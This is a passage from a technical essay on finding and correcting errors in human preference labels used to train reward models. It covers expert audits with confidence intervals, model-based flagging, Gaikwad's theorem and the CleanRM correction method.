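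These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the task was easier than checking most preference labels because the source passage was always available. An AI model that checks a claim about tax law from memory has no source to compare it with. Giving it the statute would bring the task closer to the one in the study.

The method misses a wrong label when the models agree with it. Nahum and colleagues counted the roughly 458 labels that the models agreed with as correct without checking them, so their error rates of 6% to 21% are probably underestimates. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the overall error rate would rise from 13% to 17%.

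AI models may well share the raters' mistakes, since both learn from much of the same text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models pick a famous wrong answer over an obscure right one, much as people name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. One model, for example, chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. Preference training could make this worse, since some AI judges already favor crowd workers' labels.

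Using several models only partly solves the problem. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when more than one model got a mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Models also tended to agree when asked to choose a letter from A to D after reading a random string of characters, which shared knowledge can't explain because no answer was correct.

The evidence is more favourable for reasoning problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had different models vote on 12 candidate solutions to each problem. On every benchmark that still left room for improvement, their consensus picked correct solutions more often than the other methods tested. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors. Two models that are both wrong will often disagree if a problem has many possible wrong answers, but they always agree if there are only two answers to choose from.

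A developer can measure the blind spot by checking some labels that the models did not flag. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. The models contradict 10% of the correct labels but only 40% of the wrong ones, because they share the other mistakes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80 | 720 |
| Wrong labels | 80 | 120 |

Experts who check only the 160 flagged labels will find 80 errors and may conclude that 8% of all 1,000 labels are wrong. If they also check a random 100 of the 840 unflagged labels, they should find about 14 errors. That suggests about 118 errors among the unflagged labels and 198 in total, with a margin of roughly 57.

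### An audit with experts and reference answers

The most direct method is to measure label accuracy on a random sample from each domain. For example, a developer that has sorted its prompts into 20 domains could check 100 usable comparisons in each.

**Choosing the comparisons.** If 40% of a domain's comparisons have one correct and one incorrect answer, experts must review about 250 to find 100 usable ones. The comparisons should be sampled at random, not from those an AI model has flagged, or the measured accuracy will be too low.

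An expert decides which answer is correct without seeing the label, and records a source. Where a reference answer exists, such as a statute or an official statistic, it should take priority over the expert's opinion. A second expert should redo part of the sample, since experts in some fields often disagree. If they can't settle whether a question has a correct answer, the accuracy figure should exclude it.

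**Calculating the interval.** If p is the share of n labels that favour the correct answer, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 60 correct labels out of 100, this is 60% ± 10 points. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact method Nahum and colleagues used for their error rates, gives almost the same result here and is safer when p is close to 0% or 100%.

**Allowing for 20 domains.** Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true figure, so the chance that at least one of 20 misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.02 and widens the interval around a measured 60% to about ±15 points. The lowest of the 20 results also tends to fall below that domain's true accuracy. If label accuracy were 75% in every domain, the lowest sample would still show about 67% on average.

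**Deciding what to do.** The developer should set the rules before seeing the results. Here, the developer keeps a domain's labels if the whole corrected interval is above 75%, and stops using them if the whole interval is below 50%. Domains in between need better labels or more checks. The 75% threshold is a choice, and it should be higher where mistakes are dangerous or optimisation will be strong. The figures below are invented:

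| Domain (invented) | Correct labels out of 100 | Ordinary interval | Interval allowing for 20 domains | Agreement between raters | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cooking | 90 | 84–96% | 81–99% | 83% | Keep |
| Employment law | 60 | 50–70% | 45–75% | 54% | Relabel with more time and sources |
| Food additives | 30 | 21–39% | 16–44% | 78% | Send to experts, or exclude |

In employment law, low accuracy and low agreement suggest that many raters are guessing. The developer could give raters the relevant statutes and ask them to label another 100 comparisons. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% would be too large to attribute to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. If accuracy doesn't rise, employment lawyers should label this domain instead.

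If raters usually agree about food additives but mislabel 70 of 100 comparisons, collecting more votes from them won't help. Reversing every label would raise accuracy to 70%, but it would also make the 30 correct labels wrong. It is better to read the 70 mislabelled comparisons first. If 60 of those labels favour answers containing the same false claim about one sweetener, the developer can search for that claim and correct those labels using a reference answer. Of the other 40 labels, 30 (75%) are already correct.

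Excluding a domain is cheaper but doesn't fully solve the problem. The reward model will still score answers about food additives based on what it learned from other subjects, such as giving higher scores to confident wording. The developer would also have to remove those prompts from the optimisation step or score them another way.

Expert mistakes also distort the measured accuracy of the labels. If the experts pick the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the raters, labels that are 90% accurate will appear to be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% accurate, and labels that are 30% accurate will appear to be 34% accurate. Experts who share the raters' false beliefs cause a worse problem, because they make the labels look more accurate than they are.

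The main drawback is the time required. Finding 100 usable comparisons in each of 20 domains could mean examining 5,000 in total. Xu and colleagues' experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and at that rate the work would take 1,250 to 2,500 hours, though cooking questions should go much faster than legal ones. A developer could start with the domains where disagreement, surveys or AI flags suggest a problem, but would still need to check at least a few comparisons in every domain to find errors that none of those methods detect.

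### Gaikwad's theorem

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyzes mathematically how much a flag for biased domains might help. In the theorem, a learner receives random prompts and can ask for a preference label on each. The labels are biased on some prompts, and the learner does not know in which direction. An "oracle" is a hypothetical tool that identifies the prompts with biased labels without error.

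| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of contexts on which labels are biased | 0.1 |
| ε | Size of the bias: labels there are right with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε | 0.1 |
| γ | Average reward lost by assuming the wrong direction of bias | 10 × η |
| η | Average loss that the developer will accept | γ / 10 |
| n | Number of labels the learner may request without the oracle | |
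| Q | Number of contexts the learner draws with the oracle | |

Without the oracle, the theorem states that in the worse of the two cases the average loss is at least

(γ / 4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

Here κ measures how much one label from a biased context reveals about the direction of the bias. With the oracle, a procedure exists that brings the loss down to η using at most

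Q = (1 / (2αε²)) × log(γ / η)

contexts, where log is the natural logarithm. In the example, this is 500 × 2.3, or about 1,150. The learner doesn't need labels for all of them. It skips every context that the oracle does not flag, which leaves about 115.

The two formulas don't prove that the oracle makes an otherwise impossible task feasible, because they are compatible with the oracle making no difference. In the example, where κ is 0.081, the first formula shows only that success without the oracle requires at least about 113 labels, while the second guarantees success with the oracle given 1,150 contexts. As α and ε shrink, the two bounds also grow at about the same rate.

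The larger difficulty is that the learner can use the 115 labels only if someone knows which answer is better. Its majority test classifies the raters as leaning towards the truth if most labels favour the better answer, and away from it otherwise.

Suppose 60% of labels on flagged contexts favour answers that call a sweetener dangerous. The sweetener may be dangerous and the raters right 60% of the time, or it may be safe and the raters right 40% of the time. Both cases produce the same split of labels, so collecting more labels would not show which is true. Gaikwad's suggested simulation has this structure, because the better answer switches along with the direction of the bias. We can learn from the oracle that the labels are biased here, but not which answer is right.

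The theorem makes more sense if experts check the flagged comparisons. With 115 checks, the majority test gets the direction of the bias wrong at most 10% of the time. Without a flag, experts would have to check about 1,150 random comparisons to find 115 from the biased tenth, so a perfect flag would cut their work by nine tenths.

Real flags are imperfect. A flag that catches only half of the biased contexts doubles the number of contexts the learner must draw, and false alarms waste expert time. If 10% of contexts are biased, and a flag catches 80% of them but also marks 10% of the others, only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 47% of the contexts it marks are biased.

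The theorem also assumes that the bias has the same direction in every flagged context. Raters may be mostly right about pesticides but mostly wrong about sweeteners, so a developer would need to run the test separately for each domain. With 115 expert checks per domain, testing this way is nearly the same as the audit.

### Training on noisy labels with a few clean ones

Once experts have checked some labels, a developer can also use them to correct the rest. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for ratings of single answers as good (1) or bad (0). For each answer x, they define two error rates:

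- μ(x) is the probability that raters call the answer bad when it is good.
- ν(x) is the probability that they call it good when it is bad.

If r is the recorded rating, an estimate of the true one is

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3 for a group of similar answers, and raters call 55% of them good. By the formula, the share that are actually good is (0.55 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.3), or about 42%.

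CleanRM trains a small network to estimate the error rates μ and ν for each answer. It adjusts the network until the corrected ratings resemble the clean ratings of similar answers, using optimal transport, which measures how much one set of data must change to match another. It then trains the reward model on an objective that corrects for the estimated error rates. If those rates are right, this objective equals, on average, the one that clean ratings would give.

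Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training ratings clean and corrupted the others artificially. The table shows R², the share of variation in the clean ratings that a reward model explained, where a negative value is worse than always predicting the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
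| Best of 20 other methods | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Using one error rate for the whole dataset, instead of estimating separate rates for each answer, lowered the result on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10. Language models trained with CleanRM's reward models also scored higher on three safety tests than those trained without correction.

The "clean" ratings in these experiments were the datasets' original scores, and nobody checked them against the truth. The experiments therefore show that the method can undo artificial noise, but not that it can find a false belief shared by the original raters. The method also rates one answer at a time, and the researchers leave comparisons between two answers to future work.

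CleanRM assumes that the raters' two error rates, μ and ν, add up to less than 1, meaning that raters are more likely to call an answer good when it is good than when it is bad. As the sum approaches 1, the correction becomes unstable. If both error rates are 0.4, as they might be in employment law, the formula turns a rating of 1 into 3 and a rating of 0 into −2. These values are right on average but vary so much that training needs many more ratings. If both rates are 0.7, as they might be for food additives, the assumption is false and CleanRM's guarantee no longer holds.

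A developer therefore needs an audit first, to find out which domains CleanRM could help. The clean labels must cover each of those domains, because the method estimates error rates from answers with similar text. The checked comparisons from the audit could provide clean ratings, since the experts have already judged each answer in them. The developer should set some of these comparisons aside to test the corrected reward model, so that it isn't tested on the same labels used to correct it.
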